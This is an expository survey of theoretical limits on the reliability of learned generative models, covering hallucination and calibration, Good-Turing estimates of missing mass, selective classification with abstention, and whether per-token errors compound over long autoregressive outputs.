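# Theoretical limits on the reliability of learned probabilistic generative models

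## What it means to learn an approximate distribution, and three claims about its errors

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or actions resembling the examples in its training data. It defines a probability distribution, which gives every possible output a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. The model generates an output by drawing from this distribution at random. Nobody can write the distribution down by hand, so a learning algorithm fits it to a large sample of real examples, and the result approximates the distribution those examples came from. The large language models behind chatbots are the most familiar case, and most of the theory concerns them.

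Such models sometimes produce fluent, specific statements that are false, which researchers call hallucinations or fabrications. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open-source model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Some researchers hold that errors like this follow from learning by approximation, while others regard them as a fault that developers can remove. The two sides are often defending different claims, and distinguishing those claims requires some formal definitions.

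### Text as a probability distribution

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of making them. An algorithm finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats, until an alphabet of around a hundred characters has grown into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. The model then computes the probability of a text one factor at a time:

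q(t₁ t₂ … tₘ) = q(t₁) · q(t₂ | t₁) · … · q(tₘ | t₁ … tₘ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next token given everything before it. The program writes by drawing a first token, then drawing each later token given all the previous ones. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that this factoring holds exactly for any distribution over documents. Setting aside the computation required, predicting the next word and modelling whole documents are the same task, so calling a chatbot "only autocomplete" does little to explain its errors.

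A prompt c fixes the start of the text, and the model samples a response r from the conditional distribution q(r | c). Operators can also change how tokens are chosen, for instance by always taking the most probable token or by sampling only from the k most probable. This changes the model's outputs but not the distribution it has learned.

### Training, and why the copy is imperfect

Write p for the source distribution and q for the model. The first and largest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts q to lower the cross-entropy, also called log loss: the average of −log q(x) over examples x drawn from p. An example to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs 0.69 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), one at 1/1,000 costs 6.9, and one at zero costs an infinite amount. The cross-entropy splits into two parts:

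cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over x drawn from p

H(p) is the entropy of the source, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows p exactly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss from using q in place of p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so perfect training would reproduce the source.

Training falls short of that because p is unknown and developers can only average over a finite sample. The statements in the sample also carry no true or false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article for general readers, explains. The objective rewards a true sentence only to the extent that such sentences appear in the data.

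One cause of approximation error is too little data. If a person's birthday isn't in the sample, nothing else in the sample can single out the right date. The other cause is a model too limited to represent the source, which more data would not fix. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a standard tool of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. If the only candidate endings are "her mind" and "his mind", it must be wrong half the time across the two prompts.

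*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) put numbers on both shortfalls. Its researchers trained many transformers, the neural networks behind most language models, and fitted the loss as a function of the number of adjustable parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The constant estimates the entropy of text per token. The second term is the added loss from a limited model, and the third is the added loss from limited data, including the effect of typically training on the data only once. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the last two terms are roughly 0.08 and 0.16 nats per token. They shrink as N and D grow, respectively, but stay above zero for any finite N and D. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses the same three-part form for models that refine a whole passage at once,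 so neither added loss is specific to models that write one word at a time.

### Calibration, and what post-training changes

A model with low cross-entropy tends to be well calibrated, a property statisticians first studied in weather forecasters. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Dawid was clear that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated but is no help in deciding whether to carry an umbrella.

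Kalai and Vempala applied calibration to generators. If a model is calibrated, the statements to which it gives probability z have an average probability of z in the source. A model with no information about someone's birthday might spread its probability evenly over 365 dates. It would be perfectly calibrated about that birthday, but a date drawn from it would be wrong 364 times in 365, and the resulting sentence ("She was born on 3 July") would not show that the model gave that date a probability of only 1/365. A fabrication counts as confident when the text presents it as true with no sign of doubt, whatever probability the model gave it.

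After pretraining, developers post-train the model to follow instructions, avoid certain content, and perhaps answer "I don't know" to some questions (abstention). At this stage, the goal is no longer to imitate the source. Kalai and Vempala reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show close calibration before reinforcement learning and visibly worse calibration after it. A theorem about pretrained or calibrated models therefore needs further argument before it can be applied to the product people use.

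### What a good approximation guarantees on average

Closeness to the source does give some protection against falsehood. The total variation distance TV(p, q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to the same set of outputs. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1. Let F be the set of false outputs and suppose that the source contains none, so p(F) = 0. Then the model's rate of false outputs is

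q(F) = q(F) − p(F) ≤ TV(p, q)

because F is one of the sets over which the distance takes its maximum. If a share ε of the source is false, the cap becomes ε + TV(p, q).

Training lowers the KL divergence between the source distribution p and the model q, and Pinsker's inequality uses that divergence to bound the total variation distance between them: TV(p, q) ≤ √(KL(p‖q)/2). A divergence of 0.0002 nats gives a distance of at most 0.01, so the model's rate of false outputs can exceed the source's by at most 1 percentage point. The bound is tighter if the source produces no falsehoods. All of p's probability is then on true outputs, so KL(p‖q) is at least −log(1 − q(F)), where q(F) is the model's probability of producing a false output. The same divergence then limits q(F) to about 0.02 percent.

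So approximation by itself puts an upper bound on average error but no lower bound. A large distance between the two distributions also doesn't imply falsehoods. For example, a program that only repeats one true sentence is a very poor approximation to human writing, but it never outputs anything false.

The 0.0002 nats must cover a complete output, but the fitted curve above puts the excess near 0.25 nats per token. Over ten tokens that makes 2.5 nats, which puts Pinsker's bound above 100 percent and the sharper one at about 92 percent. Part of that excess surely comes from wording and style, which don't affect truth, but the bound cannot separate the two. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, used Pinsker's inequality to show that a small loss per word may guarantee little about a long generated text. In the worst case, their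 bound is uninformative even if the excess per word shrinks in proportion to 1/T for texts of T words. Such bounds are valid, but for long text from actual models they are usually too high to be reassuring.

### What the average hides

The model can fail completely on a particular question even when the distance between p and q is tiny. If p and q have the same prompt frequencies μ(c), the distance between them is the sum, over all prompts c, of μ(c) times the distance between their response distributions for c. A prompt that occurs once in a million can therefore add at most one millionth to the total, even if the model always answers it wrongly. It also has little effect on the training loss. If the model gives the one right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, that prompt adds about seven millionths of a nat to the average loss.

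A distance of 1 percent leaves room for ten thousand such prompts. The average does limit their combined frequency. If 1 percent of all answers are wrong, the prompts that the model answers wrongly more than half the time make up less than 2 percent of the traffic. This limit applies only while the mix of prompts stays the same. If a prompt goes from one in a million during training to one in ten in use, a model that always fails on it is wrong at least a tenth of the time. Kalai and colleagues list this kind of shift among the causes of error. Their example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which training data may seldom contain.

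The number of inputs a model fails on is an equally poor guide to how often it fails. Imagine an endless list of questions in which the first has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A model that answers the first thirty correctly and all the rest wrongly errs on infinitely many inputs, but its overall error rate is below one in a billion. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) build on this fact in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They prove that with enough training data of sufficient quality, and some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, a suitable algorithm can bring the probability of hallucination as close to zero as one likes, even where errors on infinitely many inputs are unavoidable.

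Much the same goes for the observation that language models typically give every string some positive probability. Cross-entropy encourages this, since the loss is infinite if a string assigned zero probability occurs. False strings therefore have positive probability too, so a false output is always possible in principle. But if all the false strings together have a probability of one in a billion, a false output will appear on average about once in a billion draws. Kalai and Vempala readily accept that false outputs are possible, and were interested in how large their total probability has to be.

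### Three claims

The every-input claim is that every learned model gives a wrong output on at least one input, regardless of how often it errs. Testing cannot prove this, because no test covers every model, or refute it, because some inputs always remain untested. Settling it requires a proof of the claim or a counterexample that is proven to make no errors. Kalai and colleagues offer as a counterexample a system that combines a database of fixed questions with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This refutes the claim only if abstaining does not count as wrong. Abstaining does count as wrong under the definition from Xu and colleagues' 2024 proof, restated by Cossio (2025) in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, because it allows only one correct output for each input.

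The order of the quantifiers matters here too. In one version of the theorem that Cossio reports, every computable model gets some "ground truth" wrong, but which ground truth may depend on the model. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen this to a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. Both results leave open whether the ground truth in the proof resembles anything people want to know.

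The rate claim is stronger because it gives a calculable lower bound on the average share of fabrications for every model in a stated class. In Kalai and Vempala's version, with high probability over the training sample, a calibrated model fabricates at a rate close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This share estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next fact drawn from the source is absent from the sample. *Innovation* (2026) instead derives a lower bound from how often a model outputs something new.

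Experiments can test claims of this form, and *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) does so in controlled settings where the experimenters know p and can compare the lower bound with the fabrications they count. Models that meet the claim's conditions and repeatedly fall below the bound would refute it. An uncalibrated model below the bound would not, because calibration is one of those conditions. A positive error rate implies that the model fails on at least one input, since an average of zeros is zero. However, failing on some inputs does not imply a positive error rate, as the endless list of questions shows.

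The last claim, the confidence claim, is that every learned model must fabricate confidently, even one that may decline to answer. Taken literally, this is false, because a program that always outputs "I don't know" never fabricates. The version worth disputing also requires coverage, meaning the share of questions that a system answers. Evidence on that version has to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. OpenAI published such a count for two of its models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1 percent of the questions, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong.

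OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. The comparison partly supports this, since errors fell by about two thirds while the number of right answers hardly changed. But the newer model still got more than half of the questions it answered wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how many confident errors abstention can remove before it also removes most of the answers.

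## What statistics had established before neural generators, 1953 to 2010

A model's reliability depends partly on how often it will meet facts missing from its training sample. Alan Turing found a way to estimate that frequency during the Second World War. McAllester and Schapire (2000) recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that the German navy's Enigma machine used a three-letter sequence as part of its key. Operators picked the sequence from a book and often chose entries that others had used before, for instance at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current, unknown entry had already been used.

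### Turing's estimate of what a sample has missed

Turing's wartime colleague I. J. Good published the method with his permission. Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, imagined drawing N animals at random from a population whose species have unknown frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on. Species i belongs to the missing mass if all N draws miss it, which happens with probability (1 − pᵢ)^N. Adding up over species gives

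expected missing mass = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^N

The same species turns up exactly once with probability N pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1). Adding up again and dividing by N gives

expected singleton rate = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^(N−1)

The two sums differ by a single factor of (1 − pᵢ), so the share of draws whose species appears only once is a nearly unbiased estimate of the missing mass. The estimate also makes sense informally, because an animal's species would be new to someone who had seen only the other animals exactly when that species appears once in the full sample.

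Suppose a sample contains 1,000 recorded facts, 200 of which appear only once. Then about 20 percent of future draws from the same source will be facts that the sample lacks. McAllester and Schapire show that the average error of this estimate, its bias, is at most 1/N for a sample of size N, or 0.1 percentage points here.

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off for a particular sample. McAllester and Schapire proved that for any source, with probability at least 1 − δ,

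missing mass ≤ singleton rate + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ)/N)

At 95 percent confidence and N = 1,000, the added term is 0.29, so the bound guarantees only that no more than 49 percent of future draws will be new. With 100,000 records, the term shrinks to 0.03. A lower bound on fabrication requires the opposite guarantee, that the missing mass is not much smaller than the singleton rate. Their bound in that direction is weaker. It guarantees nothing at 1,000 records and still allows an error of more than 10 percentage points at a million.

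The estimator does better than these bounds suggest. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimator's mean squared error on the worst possible source is between 0.608/N and 0.618/N, or a typical error of about 2.5 percentage points for 1,000 records. No estimator can guarantee a mean squared error below 0.25/N, or a typical error of about 1.6 points. By Markov's inequality, the 0.618/N bound implies that the estimate falls within about 11 points of the truth in at least 95 percent of samples, which gives a range of roughly 9 to 31 percent for the missing mass in the example.

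Good's theory also corrects the counts of species that appear in the sample, replacing a count of r with (r + 1)·n₍ᵣ₊₁₎/nᵣ, where nᵣ is the number of species seen r times. In Shakespeare's works, Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 14,376 words that occur once and 4,343 that occur twice. Good's formula therefore reduces the count of a word that occurs once to about 0.6, and the probability this frees up goes to words that Shakespeare did not use. Efron and Thisted estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more words, and pointed out that no upper bound is possible. The sample is therefore enough to estimate the total probability of the unseen items, but not to determine how many there are or what they are.

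The estimate assumes independent draws from one unchanging source. Web pages often contain copied text, and a copied fact no longer counts as a singleton even though no independent source has repeated it. Good's result also describes only what is missing from the sample. A system could respond to a missing fact by giving no answer, so Kalai and Vempala needed further assumptions to turn the singleton rate into a lower bound on the rate of fabrication.

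### How many samples a distribution needs

Estimating a whole distribution takes far more data than estimating its missing mass. Suppose the source has k possible outcomes and the learner simply uses the observed frequencies from N draws as its model. The observed frequency of outcome i has a standard deviation of at most √(pᵢ/N). Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute errors, and the sum of √pᵢ over k outcomes is at most √k. It follows that

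expected total variation distance ≤ ½ √(k/N)

so k/(4ε²) draws are enough for an expected distance of ε. For single tokens from a vocabulary of 10,000, an expected distance of 1 percent takes at most 25 million draws. For pairs of tokens the figure is 250 billion, and for triples it is 2.5 million billion, far more than the 1.4 trillion training tokens in the example from the scaling study.

A better method cannot remove the dependence on k. Suppose 500 of 1,000 possible outcomes are valid and equally likely, with nothing to indicate which 500. After 250 draws, a learner has seen at most 250 valid outcomes. If it has seen exactly 250, then 250 of the 750 remaining outcomes are valid, and the sample gives no way to tell which. A model that picks at random among those 750 produces an invalid outcome two-thirds of the time, while one that only repeats its sample makes no errors but omits half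 of what the source produces. Averaged over the possible valid sets, every learner's total variation distance from the source is at least 1/4.

When the number of outcomes is infinite, no sample size guarantees an accurate estimate for every source. Devroye (1982) stated that for any sequence of density estimates, the expected error, measured as twice the total variation distance, can fall to zero arbitrarily slowly. Devroye (1995), in *Another proof of a slow convergence result of Birgé*, gave a short proof of a sharper version. For any estimation method and any sequence of target errors that starts low enough and shrinks towards zero, however slowly, some source keeps the method's expected error at or above the target at every sample size. This holds even if the source must be a density on the interval from 0 to 1 that never exceeds 2.

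The 500 valid outcomes suggest how this can happen. If the interval is divided into narrow cells, with density 2 on one half of each cell and 0 on the other, the learner cannot know which half of a cell is empty until a draw lands in that cell. If some cells are extremely narrow, a great many of them will still be unvisited after any given number of draws.

Learning can still be fast under these theorems, since a source that is hard for one method may be easy for another, and some features of a source can be learned without assumptions. Devroye and Györfi (2002), in *Distribution and Density Estimation*, note that for every distribution, the observed share of draws below a threshold converges to the true share, uniformly over all thresholds. Convergence in total variation distance is harder because it must hold uniformly over every set of outputs, including the set of false outputs, which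 may be as irregular as the half-empty cells. Birgé (1986) described Devroye's result as showing that estimation is impossible without uniform bounds on how smooth the densities are and how far they spread. With such bounds, statisticians had worked out the best achievable rates for the classical families. Ordinary text evidently has usable structure too, since the loss of language models fell steadily as developers added data.

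### No free lunch, and what the average is over

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) showed that the need for assumptions applies to all learning algorithms. The result concerns errors on inputs outside the training set, with each answer counted as right or wrong. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, the first has the lower expected error in as many possible worlds as the second does. This holds even if one algorithm uses cross-validation, choosing the method that best predicts held-out data, and the other chooses the method that predicts it worst.

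For example, suppose an algorithm has seen the answers to seven of ten yes-or-no questions. The other three have eight possible patterns of answers, and all eight fit the data equally well. Whatever the algorithm guesses, it gets an average of 1.5 of the three wrong across the eight patterns.

Giving every pattern the same weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin decided each answer, which leaves nothing to learn. Patterns with little regularity dominate the average. Among all the patterns of 1,000 yes-or-no answers, fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the plain list. An algorithm that looks for regularities can do well in the actual world and do badly only in hypothetical ones. Wolpert's theorem therefore rules out a proof of reliability from data alone, but it does not predict how often any algorithm will err on real questions. Sterkenburg and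 Grünwald (2022) argue that many standard algorithms are designed to take a set of assumptions as input along with the data, and that learning theory can justify these algorithms relative to those assumptions.

Some facts, such as birthdays, are nearly as unpredictable as the coin flips in Wolpert's theorem. The theorem is weak evidence about a model's grammar or arithmetic, where the regularities are strong, but much better evidence about arbitrary facts missing from the sample.

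Baxter (1999) objected that the theorem applies only when test inputs never overlap with training inputs, a case he considered of limited relevance to machine learning. His objection is less reassuring for long prompts, which are nearly always new. *Generalization to Unseen Cases* (Roos, Grünwald and colleagues, 2005) offers a better reply, using the missing mass to bound the gap between a classifier's overall error and its error on unseen inputs. The gap is at most the share of future inputs that the sample already contains. If 99 percent of future inputs are new, the two error rates differ by at most 1 percentage point, so an ordinary test on fresh data from the same source also measures performance on unseen cases.

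### The price of declining to answer

The results so far mostly concern systems that must always answer. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, studied recognition systems that may also reject an input. Say that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If the most probable answer has probability w, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − w. Rejecting is therefore cheaper whenever

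1 − w > c, which is the same as w < 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system should answer only when it is at least 80 percent sure. For an unknown birthday, w is 1/365, so the system should decline unless a rejection is penalized almost as heavily as an error. If the penalties are equal, as under a grading scheme that gives no credit for either, declining never beats guessing.

The threshold also determines how many right answers the system gives up to avoid one more error. Of the answers whose confidence just meets the threshold w, a share w is right. Slightly raising a threshold of 80 percent therefore gives up four right answers for each error it prevents. At 90 percent it gives up nine, and at 99 percent it gives up ninety-nine. Chow also showed how to compute the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. This is possible because the system would have answered the inputs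 rejected at each small increase in the threshold wrongly at a known rate.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer. This only partly solves the problem, because a false date that a model gives a probability of 0.95 will still pass any threshold below that. The rule permits errors even when the probabilities are perfect, since an answer that is 80 percent likely to be right is wrong one time in five.

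### Learners that never give a wrong answer

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, required more than a low error rate. They called a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces is correct on every input for which it outputs "yes" or "no". The program may also output "I don't know". To rule out programs that always do so, they required that, with high probability, the program gives this output on only a small share of inputs.

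Rivest and Sloan's method keeps a list of every candidate rule that fits the examples, and answers only when all the candidates agree. If the true rule is on the list, a unanimous answer is correct. For complicated rules the list would be impossibly long, so they added a teacher who breaks the rule into small parts and teaches one part per lesson. Their example is a simplified American tax definition of a dependant, split into seven steps. The resulting program can decline to classify a bizarre case, such as a great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died, rather than get it wrong. Within this setting, the every-input claim is false for programs that may abstain, even if they are required to be useful.

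Rivest and Sloan's limit on "I don't know" answers holds only while new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, dropped that condition and let an adversary choose the inputs. With high probability, the learner must never give an inaccurate answer, and it sees the true answer only after it outputs "I don't know". With a finite number *k* of candidate rules and no noise, it needs to output "I don't know" at most *k* − 1 times, because each true answer it then sees eliminates at least one candidate.

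The number of "I don't know" answers can still be very large. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only when certain properties from a list of n are all present. A learner that may guess can answer "no" whenever it is unsure and make at most n + 1 mistakes, but one that may not guess can need to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For 40 properties, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million unanswered questions. Noise increases the number even in very simple problems. By Li and colleagues' formula, a learner that estimates a coin's bias to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, must first say "I don't know" 738 times.

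El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, returned to inputs drawn from a fixed distribution and worked out the best coverage that a zero-error classifier can have. They proved that answering only when all the surviving candidates agree is optimal: no other strategy that guarantees zero error answers more inputs. With |F| candidate rules and m training examples, this strategy's coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no less than

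1 − (|F| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m

For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, the classifier answers at least 93 percent of inputs and never errs. Under the standard bound, a classifier that must answer every input has an error rate of at most 0.1 percent. Eliminating those errors may thus mean declining up to 7 percent of inputs. El-Yaniv and Wiener also constructed cases in which the coverage is nearly as low as the formula permits. In these cases, each candidate rule labels a different single input as positive, so until the positive input appears, it could be almost any unseen input.

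Arbitrary facts are a similar case. If the answer to each question is independent of all the others, the candidates agree only on questions in the sample, so a zero-error learner must decline all other questions rather than fabricate answers. The share of future questions it declines is exactly the missing mass. With the 1,000 recorded facts from earlier, it would answer about 80 percent of future questions and decline about 20 percent.

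In other cases, a learner that must never err can answer almost nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener take points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with a straight line between the arcs separating the positive points from the negative ones. However many points the learner has seen, a new one almost surely lies on the curve between two old ones, and some line that fits all the old points puts it on the wrong side. The learner must therefore decline essentially every new input. If errors are allowed, any line that fits 10,000 examples has an error rate below 0.7 percent with 95 percent confidence, according to a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote. The outcome depends on the data as well as the type of rule, since they also proved that a zero-error linear classifier can have substantial coverage when the points come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped Gaussian clusters.

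These zero-error guarantees require that the true rule is among the candidates and that the training answers contain no mistakes. Rivest and Sloan reported that their method could tolerate a little noise with a weaker guarantee. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, dropped both requirements and proved that a learner free to abstain on a shrinking share of inputs can do as well as the best candidate rule on the inputs it answers. If the best candidate is sometimes wrong, the learner may make the same mistakes instead of abstaining.

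## Whether small errors per step make long outputs fail, 2010 to 2026

The learners in the previous section make one decision about each input. A language model writes a text through hundreds or thousands of decisions, one per token, and each becomes part of the input to the next. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this way of writing dooms such models. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), he supposed that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that a text of n tokens is correct is then

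P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, a text of 1,000 tokens is correct with probability 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. At 10,000 tokens, the probability is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun wrote that this decline is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and was still calling autoregressive LLMs doomed in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

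### Drifting into unfamiliar states

The worry that small errors compound is older than large language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the program's own actions influence what it sees next. If a program learns to steer from an expert's driving, most of its examples show the road from the middle of the lane. A small steering error takes it nearer the edge, where it has few examples to copy, so a second, larger error becomes more likely.

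Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations the expert would encounter. The first mistake can come at any of T steps, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. Ross and Bagnell bound the expected number of extra mistakes by T²ε, compared with Tε if the steps did not affect each other. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.1 percent, the bound is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

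This kind of growth can occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from an example by Kääriäinen. By that formula, a predictor that errs once in 1,000 steps when given the correct previous output makes about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps when given its own. The formula fits a sequence in which one mistake makes all later outputs wrong until a second mistake reverses it.

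The growth is slower if mistakes are recoverable. Let u be the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately. Ross and colleagues show that the total extra loss is then at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T. To keep ε low, they let the program act, ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached, add the answers to the training data and train again.

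Ordinary pretraining only teaches the model to continue text that people wrote, but in use it must continue its own, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors in generated text accumulated with length. Perplexity, the standard score based on average log loss, had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per step, but only 0.40 with the average shortfall on text the model had generated itself.

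A chess game posted in an online forum debate, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, illustrates such a failure. GPT-4 played legal moves until about move 25, then wrote that Black had another rook on c8. Black had no rooks left, and all three moves GPT-4 suggested next were illegal.

### Whether the premises hold

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three premises behind LeCun's formula: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing later in the text can repair them. LeCun has himself called independence a strong assumption, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

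When e is an average over many texts, the share of texts that are correct depends on how the errors are distributed among them. An average of 0.1 percent means one error per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, no text of 1,000 tokens is correct if each contains exactly one error, but 99.9 percent are correct if one text in a thousand is wrong throughout and the rest have no errors. Errors probably cluster to some extent, because a model that has made a false claim tends to continue consistently with it. If so, the figure of 37 percent, which assumes independent errors, is too low.

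If each token has a probability of at least e of being wrong, even when every earlier token is correct, then the chance that a text of n tokens is correct is at most (1 − e)^n, whether or not the errors are independent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proves a version of this that tolerates small deviations from the reference answer, so a paraphrase need not count as an error. But the proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is one of the premises in dispute.

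The main reply in the forum debate was that models do correct errors. A model can write a wrong intermediate answer and then fix it, so the probability of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning from off track to on track. If a text goes off track with probability 0.1 percent per token and returns with probability 1 percent, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91 percent instead of falling towards zero. The ability to correct errors helps most when only the end of the text matters, as with the answer to a maths problem. A false date in a biography stays false unless the model explicitly corrects it.

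An external checker can also repair errors. If it catches and fixes 99 percent of them as they occur, the error rate per token drops from 0.1 to 0.001 percent. Then 99 percent of 1,000-token texts are correct, but only 37 percent of 100,000-token texts are. Majumdar argues that checking works better for code than for poetry, because a checker can detect many errors in code from nearby tokens, while the quality of a poem depends partly on lines not yet written. Majumdar also derives separate bounds on how errors spread in code and in poetry, but both are exponential in length, so they do not by themselves show that code degrades more slowly.

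Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens carry little risk. The errors that matter fall on "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, which depend on distant context or general knowledge. They cite a measurement that puts such tokens at about 9 percent of natural text. If there are k of them, each with error rate e_key, and the other tokens are almost always right, then

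P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k

Concentrating the errors in key tokens changes little by itself. If a 1,000-token text contains one error on average, always in one of 90 key tokens, each key token has an error rate of 1.1 percent, and the chance of a correct text is still about 37 percent. This chance falls more slowly with length only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, since even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of critical decisions. That is plausible for an argument but not for a list of a thousand birthdays, and if key tokens were always 9 percent of the text, k would grow in proportion to length. Arbuzov and colleagues call their model a synthesis and have not fitted it to data.

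### What training with log loss can guarantee

The T²ε bound starts from the average error per step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, obtained a better result by using the fact that next-token training also fits the probabilities of complete texts. Suppose there are M candidate models, one of which is the source itself, and N training texts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model q satisfies

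D²(p, q) ≤ 2 ln(M/δ)/N

where D², the squared Hellinger distance, is the sum of (√p(x) − √q(x))² over all texts x. The length of the texts does not appear in the bound.

If the expert always acts the same way in a given situation and the total score for a run lies between 0 and R, this implies that the learner's expected score falls short of the expert's by at most 8R ln(2M/δ)/N. With a million candidates (M), R = 1 and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), about 14,000 examples (N) keep the shortfall to 1 percentage point, however many steps each run has.

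The proof considers the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once during a run. Until the first departure, both face the same situations, so this probability is the same along the learner's path as along the expert's. After departing, the learner can lose at most R in total, so the proof doesn't need to multiply by the number of steps.

This is compatible with LeCun's formula, which keeps e fixed as n grows. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, the bound on the total chance of a departure stays the same as runs get longer, so the permitted error per step shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If e is 0.01/n, for example, (1 − e)^n is about 99 percent at every length.

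The conditions are demanding. One of the candidates must match the source exactly. The model must use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because otherwise ln M generally grows with length. The score must be for the whole run, because R also grows with length if each step can earn a point. Human text is partly random, and for a random expert the bound on the shortfall shrinks only like 1/√N, though it still has no length factor when R is fixed. For real networks with billions of parameters, the quantity that replaces ln M can be very large, so the theorem is more useful for understanding the role of length than for estimating actual error rates.

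Foster and colleagues also trained imitators to control a simulated walking robot and to play an Atari game. When total reward was normalized, the imitators' shortfall did not grow with the length of the run. In simplified experiments with language generation, performance depended little on length, although they describe those results as more nuanced.

### When no candidate matches the source

Probably no practical model class contains the exact distribution of human text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this case, even if some model in the class has a small squared distance s from the source distribution, training with log loss can select one whose squared distance is on the order of s times the number of tokens, up to a constant limit.

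Rare texts can lead training to select a candidate much farther from the source than the best one. Suppose the best candidate predicts one text in 10,000 badly, with 1 nat of extra loss at each of 1,000 tokens. This adds 0.1 nats to its average loss per text. Training will therefore select a candidate that predicts the rare texts well but is slightly wrong on all the others, provided its average extra loss is below 0.1 nats. That candidate's squared distance from the source can be several hundred times the best candidate's.

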